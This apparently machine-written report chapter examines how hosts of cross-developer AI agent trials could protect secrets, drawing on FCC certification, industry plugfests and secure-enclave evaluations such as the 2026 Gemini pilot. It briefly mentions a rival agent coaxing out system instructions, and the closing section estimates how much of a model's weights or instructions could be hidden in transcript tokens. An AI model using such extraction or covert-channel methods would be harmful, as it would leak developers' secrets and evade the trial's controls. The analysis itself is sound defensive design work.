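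### Assets and protections

In this table, a protection is technical if it blocks or limits the leak, and contractual if it depends on people keeping a promise.

| Asset | Who could see it | How long it stays valuable | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Host staff and cloud provider, if the agent runs on their machines | A year or more | Technical: the developer keeps the agent on its own servers |
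| Size and architecture | Host staff and cloud provider; rivals, as a rough estimate | Mostly until release | Technical against rivals (a fixed message clock); contractual for host staff and cloud provider |
| System instructions and tool design | Host staff, if they run the harness; the rival's agent, if it can coax them out | Possibly several versions | Partly technical (filters); otherwise contractual |
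| Messages to the partner | The rival's agent, always; host staff; the rival, through logs or transcripts | Mostly until release | None against the rival's agent; technical limits on logging and volume; contractual limits on later use |
| Private reasoning and tool records | Host staff, if they collect them; the rival's agent, if an attack works | Beyond release, because users see only part of them | Technical (the host withholds them); contractual for host staff |
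| Abilities and weaknesses | Host staff; the rival, for its own pairing; the public, if the host publishes | Abilities until release, weaknesses until the developer fixes them | Contractual |
| Existence and launch date | Host staff, cloud provider and other entrants; the public, through rumour | Until the announcement | Contractual; a fixed calendar helps a little |
| Safety failures found before release | Host staff; the rival in that pairing; possibly courts and the public later | Possibly years, if there is a dispute | Contractual, and weak if the agent is dangerous |
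| The host's test tasks | Every entrant's agent; every entrant that keeps logs | Until the host retires them | None against the agents; technical limits on logging; contractual ban on training |

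## How do test laboratories keep an unannounced phone or router secret?

Makers of phones and routers routinely hand secret products to outsiders. They can't sell these products in the United States without approval under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). To check that the radio inside won't interfere with other equipment or expose people to too much radiation, the FCC requires test results, photographs, circuit diagrams and the manual, then publishes part of this file.

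This example uses invented dates to show the actual order of steps in FCC approval. A manufacturer plans to launch a phone on 1 September. In April it sends samples to a private laboratory, which measures the radio signals and writes a test report. In May a certification body, a private organisation that the FCC recognises for this purpose, reviews the report and the rest of the application. The certification body approves the phone on 1 June, and the approval (the "grant") takes effect when it appears on the FCC's website. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), everything in the file without confidential status becomes public at the same time.

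### At the laboratory

Laboratory staff handle a phone months before the public sees it. The main rule that binds them is ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), incorporates it into the FCC's rules. A laboratory must be accredited under the standard before it can test phones for FCC certification, and the accreditation body must reassess it at least every two years.

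Clause 4.2 of the standard's 2017 edition requires a laboratory to make legally enforceable commitments to protect all the information it obtains or creates during its work. The laboratory must keep this information confidential unless the customer has made it public or agreed to its release, and it must tell the customer beforehand what it intends to publish. If a law compels the laboratory to disclose something, it must notify the customer unless the law forbids it to. The duty of confidentiality also covers contractors, committee members and people from outside bodies who act for the laboratory.

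The word "creates" is important for a host testing agents because the transcripts don't exist until the host runs the test. A contract that protected only what the developer supplied would not cover them.

The clause requires confidentiality but lets the laboratory decide how to maintain it. It doesn't limit how many engineers may see a phone or stop a laboratory from testing two rivals' phones in the same week. A laboratory that breaks its promise could be sued, and it could lose its accreditation and the business of the manufacturers who choose and pay it.

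There is little public evidence on how well laboratories keep unreleased products secret. In its 2026 order, the FCC noted that laboratories have "privileged and early access" to confidential information about new products. It thought the risk of theft was greatest for new technologies. FCC staff must also review applications for these technologies, which usually takes two to six weeks. The FCC therefore promised a faster review to manufacturers that use laboratories in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements. Those laboratories tested only about 16% of newly approved devices in 2024. The FCC had also stopped recognising 23 laboratories that it judged to be under the control of a foreign adversary.

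As an example of the danger, the FCC cited Chinese phones that resembled Apple's iPhone X within months of its release. Rivals could buy an iPhone X in a shop by then, so the example is evidence of fast copying, not of a laboratory leak. In the same document, the FCC asked the industry how well its rules and ISO/IEC 17025 prevent theft, and what contractual, technical and procedural safeguards manufacturers need. It took comments until July 2026. An AI developer shouldn't accept a host's accreditation as proof that its secrets are safe, since the regulator itself had to ask how well the accreditation standard prevents theft.

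### Before the grant, secrecy is automatic

The certification body and the FCC's staff see the application next. Certification bodies need accreditation under a related standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which has its own confidentiality clause. FCC staff must obey the Trade Secrets Act, which prohibits unauthorised disclosure of certain confidential information.

US agencies generally have to open their records on request, but the FCC doesn't routinely open an application for equipment approval to the public until the approval takes effect. This rule is in section 0.457(d) of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in the version in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Records not routinely available for public inspection*). Anyone who wants to see the application sooner must give persuasive reasons. The manufacturer doesn't have to request this protection, and it can try to prolong it by asking the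 FCC to postpone the date the approval takes effect.

After that date the file is public unless the manufacturer has asked under section 0.459 for particular documents to stay confidential. The manufacturer has to explain, among other things, how far it has already disclosed the information and why it needs secrecy for the period it proposes. Stamping "confidential" on a page isn't enough. The FCC may leave a request undecided until somebody asks to see the material, and it keeps the material confidential in the meantime.

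### Which documents stay secret, and for how long

The FCC's guidance document 726920 applies these rules to each type of document in an application. The position shown here is from *Administrative* (Szeliga, 2020), a presentation to certification bodies.

| Document | Secret for up to 180 days after the grant? | Secret indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Schematics, block diagram, parts list, operational description | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer justifies it |
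| Details of the radio software and its security | Yes, automatically | Yes, automatically |
| Internal photos, user manual | Yes | Only under special conditions |
| External photos, photos of the test set-up | Yes | No |
| Test report, radiation-exposure information, identity label and its location, signed attestations, cover letters | No | No |

Long-term confidentiality covers how the phone is built. Its schematics, for example, can remain trade secrets for years after the launch because owners don't normally see them. Short-term confidentiality mostly covers what customers will see at launch, such as the phone's appearance and its manual. Internal photos usually can't stay secret after the launch, because a rival can buy the phone and open it. But a manufacturer can keep them secret indefinitely if, for example, it has sealed the circuit board in epoxy, or if it doesn't supply the device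 to the public and files an NDA with the application.

A manufacturer normally cannot withhold the documents that let an outsider check a device's approval, which identify the device, give the measurements and record who vouched for them. According to the FCC's *Equipment Authorization Administrative Issues* (2016), a manufacturer may, in exceptional circumstances, ask for indefinite secrecy for external photos and other documents that don't normally qualify, but the certification body must first get the FCC's approval.

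### From 45 days to 180

Before 2004, a manufacturer could ask the FCC to keep a few kinds of technical document secret indefinitely, but it could not keep photographs secret for a few weeks. This was a problem because manufacturers generally needed approval before they could import phones and send them to shops, and approval put the photographs online. In June 2004 the FCC introduced a secrecy period of 45 days from approval, which a manufacturer could extend once by another 45 days if it asked at least seven days before the period ended. SpectrumTalk's *Equipment Approval and Early Revelation of New Models*, a post on a blog about radio regulation, reproduces the FCC's notice.

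The FCC's *Short-Term Confidentiality Policy*, another early version of the scheme, allowed a limited number of 45-day extensions. By 2020 confidentiality was limited to 180 calendar days from the grant, and Szeliga told certification bodies that the FCC would make no exception for the pandemic. This limit comes from guidance. The FCC (2015) proposed writing its existing confidentiality practices into its rules, but the August 2026 text of section 0.457 still has no 180-day limit.

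Secrecy can end earlier if the manufacturer starts marketing the device. Under both early versions of the scheme, the manufacturer then had to notify the FCC or the certification body at once, so that the withheld documents could go online. The FCC reasoned that a manufacturer no longer had grounds for secrecy once it was advertising the product.

For the invented phone, the 180 days run from 1 June to 28 November. If it launches on 1 September, the photos and the manual become public that day. If the launch slips to January, they become public on 28 November, about five weeks before anyone can buy the phone. The manufacturer can avoid this only before the grant, by withdrawing the application and filing again later or by asking for a later effective date. Once the secrecy has expired, the manufacturer needs the FCC's special approval to restore it, and copies may already be on other websites.

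### Stock in the country before approval

A phone maker also has to get thousands of phones into shops while keeping them secret. Small exceptions for unauthorised devices have existed for a long time. Szeliga listed limits of 4,000 imported units for testing and evaluation and 400 for trade shows, where a sign must state that the device is not authorised. The manufacturer can demonstrate a device before approval, but a trial with ordinary users needs an experimental licence.

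The FCC's *Allowing Earlier Equipment Marketing and Importation Opportunities* (2021) went much further. Before a device is approved, a manufacturer may now import up to 12,000 units to package and deliver to shops. It must already have applied to a certification body, keep legal ownership of the units, and have a way to get them back if the application fails. Each unit needs a visible temporary label forbidding anyone to operate it, or to display or deliver it to consumers, before approval. The FCC had first proposed a limit of 4,000 units, but companies replied that this wouldn't cover the country's large stores and phone shops.

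The 2021 rules also let a manufacturer advertise a device and sell it to consumers before approval, provided it tells them that delivery depends on approval. No customer may receive the device until it is approved.

These changes should make secrecy easier, although the FCC adopted them mainly to help companies launch faster and gauge demand. If the phones are already in stockrooms, the manufacturer can time the grant for a few days before the launch, which gives rivals less time to read the file. Pre-orders make secrecy harder, because a company that has shown customers a picture of the phone can hardly claim that its external photos are still secret.

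### Leaks from the public file

The best-documented leaks come from public FCC filings. SpectrumTalk listed several products that these filings had revealed before their makers announced them, including Cisco's FlipShare TV, a video-streaming system, in 2009. The post suggested that the manufacturers didn't know about the 2004 secrecy option. It also said that a company could instead ask its certification body to delay notifying the FCC until the last minute.

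A manufacturer that uses the option correctly still leaves a public record of its request. The FCC's *OET Exhibits List* for one device approved in 2007 gives the date each document became public. The external photos appeared on 13 January 2008, 90 days after the first documents, which fits a 45-day period with one extension. But the letter asking for short-term secrecy was public from 15 October 2007, so for three months anyone could see that the company had a new device and wanted to keep it hidden.

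Apple dealt with this problem by announcing the original iPhone before it had FCC approval. Steve Jobs presented the phone in January 2007, almost six months before it went on sale, and explained that Apple would rather introduce it than let the FCC do so.

### Wi-Fi and Bluetooth

Most phones and routers also carry the Wi-Fi or Bluetooth name. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, the industry associations that own these trademarks, license them for products that have been through their certification programmes. The programmes operate under private contracts, so public-records law doesn't require the associations to release their files. Both publish searchable databases of certified products but have allowed members to delay a listing until they announce the product. An early listing can reveal a product's name, much as an FCC filing can.

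Wi-Fi certification is closer to a cross-developer trial than FCC testing is, because it checks whether a product works with other companies' equipment. The laboratory connects the new router to a test bed of known devices from several vendors. Those vendors don't attend the test or receive its results, so they learn nothing about the router from it.

A host could do the same with agents by keeping a set of released agents from each developer and running each new one against them. This would be cheap and fairly safe, but it would not test two unreleased agents, B and C, together. The method works for Wi-Fi because every device follows the same detailed technical standard, so an older device is a reasonable stand-in for a newer one. Agents have no equally detailed standard for bargaining or dividing up a task.

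### What the FCC proposed in 2026

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted on 22 July, could add further sensitive documents to each application. According to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter, the FCC proposes that applicants list every hardware and software component with its producer, place of production and share of the device's value. A rival could learn a manufacturer's suppliers and much of its cost structure from this list. Manufacturers can already keep a parts list secret indefinitely, and they will presumably want the same protection for the new documents.

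The FCC also proposed tighter rules on importing, marketing and operating devices before approval if they are on its Covered List of products it considers a national security risk. The FCC (2026) set September deadlines for comments and replies, and some parties asked for more time.

### What a host could borrow

The FCC's scheme protects some secrets for longer than others, which would suit agents well. A developer could keep an agent's weights, system instructions and private reasoning confidential indefinitely, as a phone maker does with its schematics. The agent's existence and abilities need protection only until release, like a phone's appearance.

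The scheme also guarantees the public a basic set of facts by the time customers can receive the product, because no customer can receive a phone before the grant, and the grant opens the file to the public. An equivalent rule for agents would make certain facts about a trial public by the day of release. Unlike the FCC, the host would probably have to keep the agent's existence secret until then, since developers are unlikely to enter a trial that announces their product.

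Without the 180-day limit, a developer could keep a bad result secret indefinitely by repeatedly postponing its release. But the FCC counts the 180 days from the grant, so a manufacturer can avoid the limit by withdrawing its application before then. A host that counted from the day a trial's results became final would have the same problem, because a developer that saw B and C failing could pull out before that day. Counting from the first day of testing would prevent this.

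The FCC can impose such terms because a phone maker can't sell phones in the US without its approval. A cross-developer trial would be voluntary, at least at first, and developers that disliked the end date could stay away. A host would therefore probably have to make fewer facts public than the FCC does, or find a funder or customer that insists that developers take part.

### Where the comparison fails

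The laboratory compares the phone with a fixed limit, so the result depends only on the phone, and the manufacturer can decide on its own what to ask the FCC to keep confidential. A score of 31% for B with C depends on both agents, so a report on B's agent is also a report on C's. If B releases its agent in June and C plans to release in October, B's confidentiality period will end while C's information still needs protection. The FCC's rules don't address this problem, because an FCC test report doesn't normally include information about a competitor's unreleased product.

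No rival sees the phone during FCC testing. The laboratory, the certification body and the FCC don't sell phones, so promises of confidentiality cover most of the risk. In cross-play, one developer's agent has to read what a rival's agent writes, and ISO/IEC 17025 binds the laboratory and the people who act for it but not the rival's agent.

A rival can learn a phone's frequency bands and power levels from its test report, but it can't build the phone from them. It could, however, use the transcripts of an agent's trial as training data. The public part of an agent's file would therefore have to contain scores and descriptions of failures without the full record of the trial.

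Finally, an FCC certificate covers every later unit that is identical to the tested sample, apart from normal variation in mass production. But a developer can change an agent's instructions soon after the trial, so the host would need a separate rule against such changes, like Arena's.

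## How do rival vendors' prototypes meet at interoperability events?

Rivals connect their unfinished products to each other at interoperability events, also known as plugfests, whereas no rival sees a phone at an FCC laboratory. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a not-for-profit standards body, has run one such series, Plugtests, since 1999. ETSI now holds about eight a year, each usually lasting five days, according to its *Testing and interoperability*. The 25 participants that ETSI (2016) listed for an event on network software included direct competitors, among them Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei and two firewall makers, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

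### Six months of preparation

ETSI's *How to organize a Plugtest Event* divides the work into proposal, preparation, the Plugtest and dissemination. Proposal and preparation together normally take about six months. In the proposal phase, an industry group commits to the event, and ETSI helps it settle the technical scope, date, place, equipment and deadlines.

They also set a minimum number of vendors, which varies by event. Other organisers may shrink an event if too few companies come. UNH-IOL's *NVMe® Plugfest #25* (2026), from a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire, offered a large network built from several members' equipment for a June 2026 plugfest on data storage, but only if enough members took part. Otherwise the laboratory would run only its standard tests.

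A Plugtest also needs a published standard, or at least a public draft. The standard defines which messages two products exchange and how each must respond, so vendors that have never been in contact can build products that should work together. If the products fail, engineers can check whether one of them departed from the standard or the standard was ambiguous. ETSI runs the events mainly to find such ambiguities.

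During preparation, ETSI and the vendors meet mostly online to write the tests, schedule the sessions and arrange any pre-testing. Vendors can do some pre-testing before anyone travels by connecting their equipment over a network, which may extend an event to several weeks.

In February 2025 ETSI held an event on NGSI-LD, a standard for exchanging data between systems such as those of smart cities. Every company, "observers included", had to register by 24 January and sign the Rules of Engagement and an NDA by 31 January. ETSI gave companies access to the event's online workspace only after they had signed, and testing ran from 24 to 28 February.

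### A week of paired sessions

Schmitting's *Approbation of new technologies and ETSI specifications in Europe using Plugtests service* describes an event that ETSI held in Lannion, France, in 2009. Eight companies, including Ericsson, brought equipment for IMS, a system that carries phone calls over internet-style networks. The venue opened on a Friday so they could install the equipment, check its connections and run informal tests. Recorded testing ran from Sunday to Thursday, with several half-day sessions running in parallel, and everyone met on the final morning to wrap up.

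At a Plugtest, every team meets every other team at least once, and an engineer who knows how to operate each product stays with it. The two teams in a session choose a secretary, follow the written test step by step and judge it only by what a user would notice. For example, if B's network is calling C's and the phone on C's side doesn't ring at step four, the secretary records a failure at that step. Separate codes cover tests that one product doesn't support and tests that ran out of time. Notes may not name a company or product, and both teams must agree on the results before the secretary submits them. The teams aren't supposed to debug their equipment during these sessions, but they can arrange private ones for any purpose, and nobody records the results of those.

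The event had 56 sessions, enough for each of the 28 pairs among its eight vendors to meet twice. Even so, the teams completed only 495 of the 2,805 possible tests between networks, about 18%.

Few people receive the log of a failed session. The two teams analyse some of the recorded traffic between their products during the session, and a more detailed check against the standard follows. Under ETSI's *Plugtests Service Contract*, which it uses to hire outside specialists for these events, test results belong to ETSI and "the participants for the tests they have performed". Other vendors presumably see only the final report, which contains anonymous statistics. ETSI sends that report to the committee responsible for the standard, with suggestions for improving it. ETSI (2025) announced the report on the NGSI-LD event in July, about four months after the tests.

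### What the participants sign

ETSI doesn't appear to publish the NDA that participants sign, but the specialists' contract contains detailed terms for protecting participants' secrets. The specialists can't copy confidential information or reverse-engineer a prototype. They may use the information only to support the event, which includes testing, writing reports and "modifying the Receiving Participant's own technology or product to address identified interoperability problems". Hired specialists seldom have a product of their own to modify, so ETSI probably wrote this wording for the vendors.

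Other organisers publish their participants' rules in full. OPNFV, an open-source project for network software, stated in its Rules of Engagement (OPNFV (2016)) that "The PlugFest is not a certification process". Participants had to keep the results confidential until 60 days after the event and could never use them in comparative marketing. They could announce that they had taken part, according to the Linux Foundation. OPNFV also warned companies that rivals might learn about their products' features and performance, and advised any company uncomfortable with this not to attend.

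HbbTV's *Registration Form and Participation Agreement* (2025) covers a test event in Milan for televisions that combine broadcasts with internet services. Information about pre-release products "shall, at all times, be assumed Confidential Information", and participants must keep it secret for five years. A company may decline any test partner, but it must make a reasonable effort to test with at least one. Anyone who learns more than the test requires must tell the organiser, without revealing what they learned, and leave the event.

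Secrecy periods vary between industries. SNIA, a data-storage association, set a one-year secrecy period for a September 2026 plugfest and forbade participants to tell outsiders about anyone's problems. BACnet International's *Non-disclosure Agreement Policy* sets a five-year period for makers of building-control equipment, and every attendee signs personally.

### Prototypes and certificates

ETSI accepts early prototypes as long as they support the standard being tested. If two companies interpret a sentence in the standard differently, discovering this from prototypes is much cheaper than discovering it from finished products. The organisers can also change a draft standard more easily than a widely used one.

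Plugtests don't issue certificates because their results are a poor basis for certification. Vendors may change a prototype the following week, and Schmitting points out that A may not work with C even if A works with B and B works with C. Certification would probably also make companies hold back their least finished products, which gain most from testing.

The USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), the association behind the USB connector, instead describes its workshops as "certification events" that are "not meant for debug". At its December 2022 workshop, members shipped in two samples of each product and did not attend. If a company replaced a device that broke down, all of that device's earlier tests became void.

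Certification and repair can also happen at the same event. PCI-SIG, which oversees the PCI Express connection inside computers, tests products against both its own equipment and other members' products, according to Teledyne LeCroy, a maker of test instruments. A product must pass at least 80% of the interoperability tests and all the required compliance tests, according to Electronic Design's *PCI 5.0 Express Transmitter Validation* (2021). An interoperability threshold below 100% seems sensible because a rival's faulty product can cause a failure. In *What products achieved PCIe 5.0 compliance*, the chip designer Rambus described four days of testing, four nights of bug fixing and 29 interoperability sessions.

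Bluetooth's UnPlugFests are closest to a cross-developer trial in the products they admit. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Getting ready for interoperability testing at UPF*, members bring "unreleased and unannounced" products to a neutral venue closed to the public. Software pairs them for one-hour sessions, and a typical event has nearly 150 devices. Bluetooth SIG wants people who can fix the product they are testing, and excludes resellers and distributors.

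| Series | Who may enter | Can others watch? | Certificate? | May entrants advertise with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI Plugtests | Any company with a product that supports the standard | Yes, if their company signs | No | Participants' terms not public |
| HbbTV, Milan, 2025 | Any company testing its own equipment or content | No provision for observers | No | No |
| Bluetooth UnPlugFest | Members bringing or supporting a prototype | No | No | No |
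| USB-IF workshop, December 2022 | Members, by post | No | Yes | Workshop rules don't cover it |

The published rules of HbbTV, OPNFV and Bluetooth do not expressly ban participants from taking photographs, though a picture of a prototype would presumably count as confidential information. In its *Member Event Participation Agreement* (2019), Bluetooth SIG even reserves the right to film the event.

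### Why rivals accept this

At a Plugtest, a vendor's own engineers operate its device, see where it fails and take it home, so the vendor doesn't have to trust anyone else with it. Schmitting lists the benefits to the vendor, including the chance to "achieve in one week what would otherwise take months". A fault costs less to fix before customers have the product, and rivals can't advertise the failure.

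FiRa Consortium's *Eligibility & Registration*, which covers events on ultra-wideband radio, bars members other than the host from attending without a test platform, and only the host may come just to observe. A company that gossips about a competitor's prototype therefore risks gossip about its own. OPNFV could also refuse to let a rule-breaker attend again.

These pressures probably matter more than the threat of a lawsuit. Under the HbbTV agreement, a company whose secrets leak can ask a court to stop further disclosure, but it can't recover lost profits from the company that leaked them. Companies may accept this because the standard is public, and a rival mostly learns how well a product follows it.

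The vendors at Lannion rated the event 4.6 out of 5, and all said they wanted another. ETSI surveyed only companies that had chosen to come, so the results are not evidence about those that stayed away. By 2011 ETSI had run more than 100 events with over 3,000 engineers, which is perhaps more telling.

### Replacing the device with an agent

A host could adopt many of these rules unchanged. Every company, including observers, would sign before it received any access, and again for each new event. Each developer would keep an engineer on call for its agent, both teams in a test would agree on the recorded result, and nobody would receive a certificate or use the scores in advertising. ETSI's rule that every team tests with every other suits a trial better than HbbTV's free choice of partners, because developers B and C might never choose to test together, even if theirs is the pairing that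 fails.

Six months of preparation would be harder to arrange for AI agents, because developers may not know that far ahead which agent will be ready. The host should therefore set the dates and tasks and let each developer enter its newest agent shortly before the event. Testing could be remote, since nobody has to ship equipment.

The main thing missing is a standard to test against. Public protocols cover how agents exchange messages but not what the words in them mean. The host could write a task sheet that gives each agent's instructions and tools and defines success, for example that both agents record the same price and delivery date. Checking results against the sheet would show that B and C had failed but not which was at fault. If B takes "deadline" to mean the day the goods leave and C takes it to mean the day they arrive, neither has broken a rule. The host could collect such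 cases into a shared glossary, much as ETSI sends ambiguities back to its committees. Since ETSI accepts draft standards, a first trial could probably start with a short draft of this kind.

An agent trial would also have to replace ETSI's result codes with success rates over many runs. Software would score the runs, and people would spot-check them. If a run takes 15 minutes and the host can do 25 at once (both numbers are guesses), the 200 runs for one pair take two hours and the full 2,000 take 20 hours. An agent trial could therefore cover its whole list of tests in a week, unlike the event in Lannion.

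The spare time matters because developers can change an agent overnight. If B rewrites its agent's instructions on Monday evening, repeating the 800 runs that include that agent would take another eight hours. Two developers' changes can also cancel out. In the cat-and-dog game, the pair still fails if each developer switches to the other's light signal. Engineers at a plugfest can agree in person who will change what, and the standard often specifies this, but the host would have to pass such messages between developers that may not want to talk directly. The host could allow changes for the first three days, then freeze every agent and repeat all the runs. After that it could apply USB-IF's rule, so that replacing an agent would void all its results.

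The confidentiality terms need the most rewriting. ETSI's wording lets a company modify its own product to fix an interoperability problem, which is harmless if an engineer corrects a few lines of code. But an AI developer could argue that training its model on C's messages also fixes the B–C failure. The contract should allow changes to instructions and code but forbid training on a partner's text. A ban on copying makes little sense if each agent runs on its developer's servers, because the logs are copies. The contract would need to limit logging and set a deletion date instead.

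Bluetooth SIG's *Confidentiality policy* (2026) protects written information only if its owner marks it confidential, and the duty to protect it lasts two years. An agent won't reliably label thousands of messages, so HbbTV's approach of treating everything as confidential is safer. An agreement for testing agents would also have to drop the bar on recovering lost profits, since C's messages could be worth far more to a rival than a television's test results.

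## Can a host run two secret models without seeing inside either?

If each developer runs its own agent, it keeps control of its weights but can log its rival's messages. If the host runs both agents, the developers have to trust it with their weights. A secure enclave might avoid both problems.

### What an enclave does, step by step

Suppose developer B wants to run its agent on a computer that the host rents from a cloud company. On an ordinary computer, the cloud company's staff could in principle read B's weights from memory. They could also run a different program from the one B asked for and send back made-up results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both.

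Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if one character of the file changes. To make a digital signature, the owner signs data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An enclave chip derives its own private key from secret numbers that its maker burns into it. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

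A test would use these tools in the following order.

1. The enclave starts, and the chip creates a temporary key. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. An engineer who pulled out the memory modules would find only scrambled data.
2. As the software loads, each layer takes a hash of the next one, from the low-level firmware up to the program that runs the model.
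3. B sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created. This report is the attestation, and the random number shows that it isn't a copy of an old one.
4. B checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. B can find the expected hashes by building the software from published source code, provided that the build always produces an identical file, or it can ask an auditor to do this.
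5. If everything matches, B opens an encrypted connection using the enclave's new public key and sends its weights.
6. The enclave runs the model, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Large AI models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs), which need protection too. Nvidia's Hopper chips were the first GPUs with an enclave mode, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). A Hopper chip works with an enclave on the computer's main processor, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them.

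B still has to trust the chip maker, usually Intel or AMD, because the lowest layers of software are closed and nobody else can rebuild them. The protection also fails if the chip maker and the cloud company work together against B, or if somebody extracts the chip's secret keys.

### Hiding two companies' secrets from each other

An enclave keeps the cloud company out, but it doesn't stop the software inside from leaking data. If B's code copied the host's tasks to B's servers, the attestation would still be valid, because it shows only which software is running. Anyone who puts a secret into the enclave therefore needs to know what the software will do with it.

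Trask and colleagues illustrate the simple case with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and stops. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then sends in their balance.

AI companies can't do quite the same, because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's grading code. But most of this code consists of basic operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, from public libraries like PyTorch. The secret is how the developer combines them. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party black out parts of its code, while a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data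 over a network. The other party can then approve the code without reading all of it.

### The August 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind and four partners announced on 27 August 2026 that they had tested a proprietary model this way. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that collects each party's code and data, obtains approvals and starts the run. AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute, ran the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

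The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap member of its family, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts, which no model had processed before, covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

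In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party launches and pays for the enclave, which lets that party switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege. Both parties then check the attestation, and they can exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark so that each can write compatible code. After both upload their real code and data, each reviews the other's code with the secret parts blacked out, and syft-restrict confirms that those parts call only approved operations. PySyft runs nothing until both have approved, and the result goes only to the parties they chose beforehand.

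In AVERI's run, only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and Gemini's answers, and its staff graded the answers without seeing the model's weights. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, which draws on Carly Tryens's account for AVERI. The pilot is evidence that the method works on a real model, but the partners published no safety score, so it isn't evidence of how safe that model is.

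Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the running time. AVERI dated the work to July and August. Trask and colleagues put an enclave's computing overhead below 5%, a figure from Nvidia's 2023 tests of its own chip. Overhead can be higher for more intrusive tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reports that the policy group Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38% with software that examines a model's internal activity. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

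OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, as described in its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an openly available model, as a stand-in for its own, and the UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. Moving the files into the enclave and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds. Because nothing secret was at stake, the rehearsal tested the software but couldn't show whether a company would trust the method with something valuable. The 2026 pilot is better evidence on that point, because Google supplied real weights and the evaluators supplied unpublished questions.

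### What the pilot didn't protect

Trask and colleagues admit that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code or restrict it to the approved list. Google ran the model partly on its own proprietary software because replacing that software with open-source versions would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact file to check them because the build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

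The protection assumes that the cloud company has little reason to act against the people using the enclave. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which was also the company AVERI wanted to keep the prompts from. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google could have seen them only by deliberately abusing its verification service or hiding something in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. The pilot mainly aimed to keep the prompts from accidentally ending up in Google's training data, and the enclave guards well against accidents. Rivals in a trial would also have to worry about deliberate spying.

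Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had also been on general sale for more than a year. Anyone could already question it, so Google was protecting the model's weights but not its existence or abilities. If the model had been unreleased, its answers would have been confidential too, and AVERI read and held all of them.

The name "double-blind" is also open to dispute. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received the drug, so their expectations can't bias the results. The partners instead meant that neither side could see the other's secret. AVERI's staff knew they were testing Gemini when they graded the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argued that existing methods did too little to protect evaluators' confidentiality. Its term, "mutual privacy", fits better. If a host called its trial double-blind,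 readers might assume that the graders didn't know whose agents they were scoring. An enclave doesn't hide that from graders. The host would have to remove the names from the transcripts, and a grader might still recognise an agent's style.

### Three ways to connect rivals' agents

The pilot combined one secret model with one secret set of questions. A trial between B and C has two secret models and a secret set of tasks, and the models have to exchange messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes two aspects of confidential computing: protecting the data that goes into a model and protecting the model itself. A trial needs both kinds of protection for each developer.

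In the simplest layout, each agent stays on its developer's servers, and the host passes messages between them through an API. Each developer can use whatever chips and harness it likes, but the logging problem remains. The host also can't tell which model is answering. B could switch to a different model halfway through the trial, or have an engineer correct the agent's messages, and the host would have only B's word that it hadn't.

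Alternatively, the host could rent one large enclave and run both agents inside it. Messages would pass between the agents without reaching either developer's servers, and the host could see only the results everyone agreed to release. Attestation would show which code and weights were running. After release, a developer could also use attestation to prove that its public product has the same weights, which would be stronger evidence than the written confirmation Arena requires. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on ways to verify claims about AI systems, reports that it is achievable with current methods to prove which version of a model is running.

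The weakness of a shared enclave is that it holds B's weights alongside C's code. If a fault or hidden function let C's code read B's part of the memory, it could hide some of B's weights in the agreed results, though there wouldn't be much room. Suppose C receives ten failed transcripts, each with 40 messages of 500 tokens, for a total of 200,000 tokens. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, each can carry up to 17 bits, so the transcripts could hold up to about 0.4 megabytes. That is roughly a millionth of a 400-gigabyte model, but B's system instructions would fit easily.

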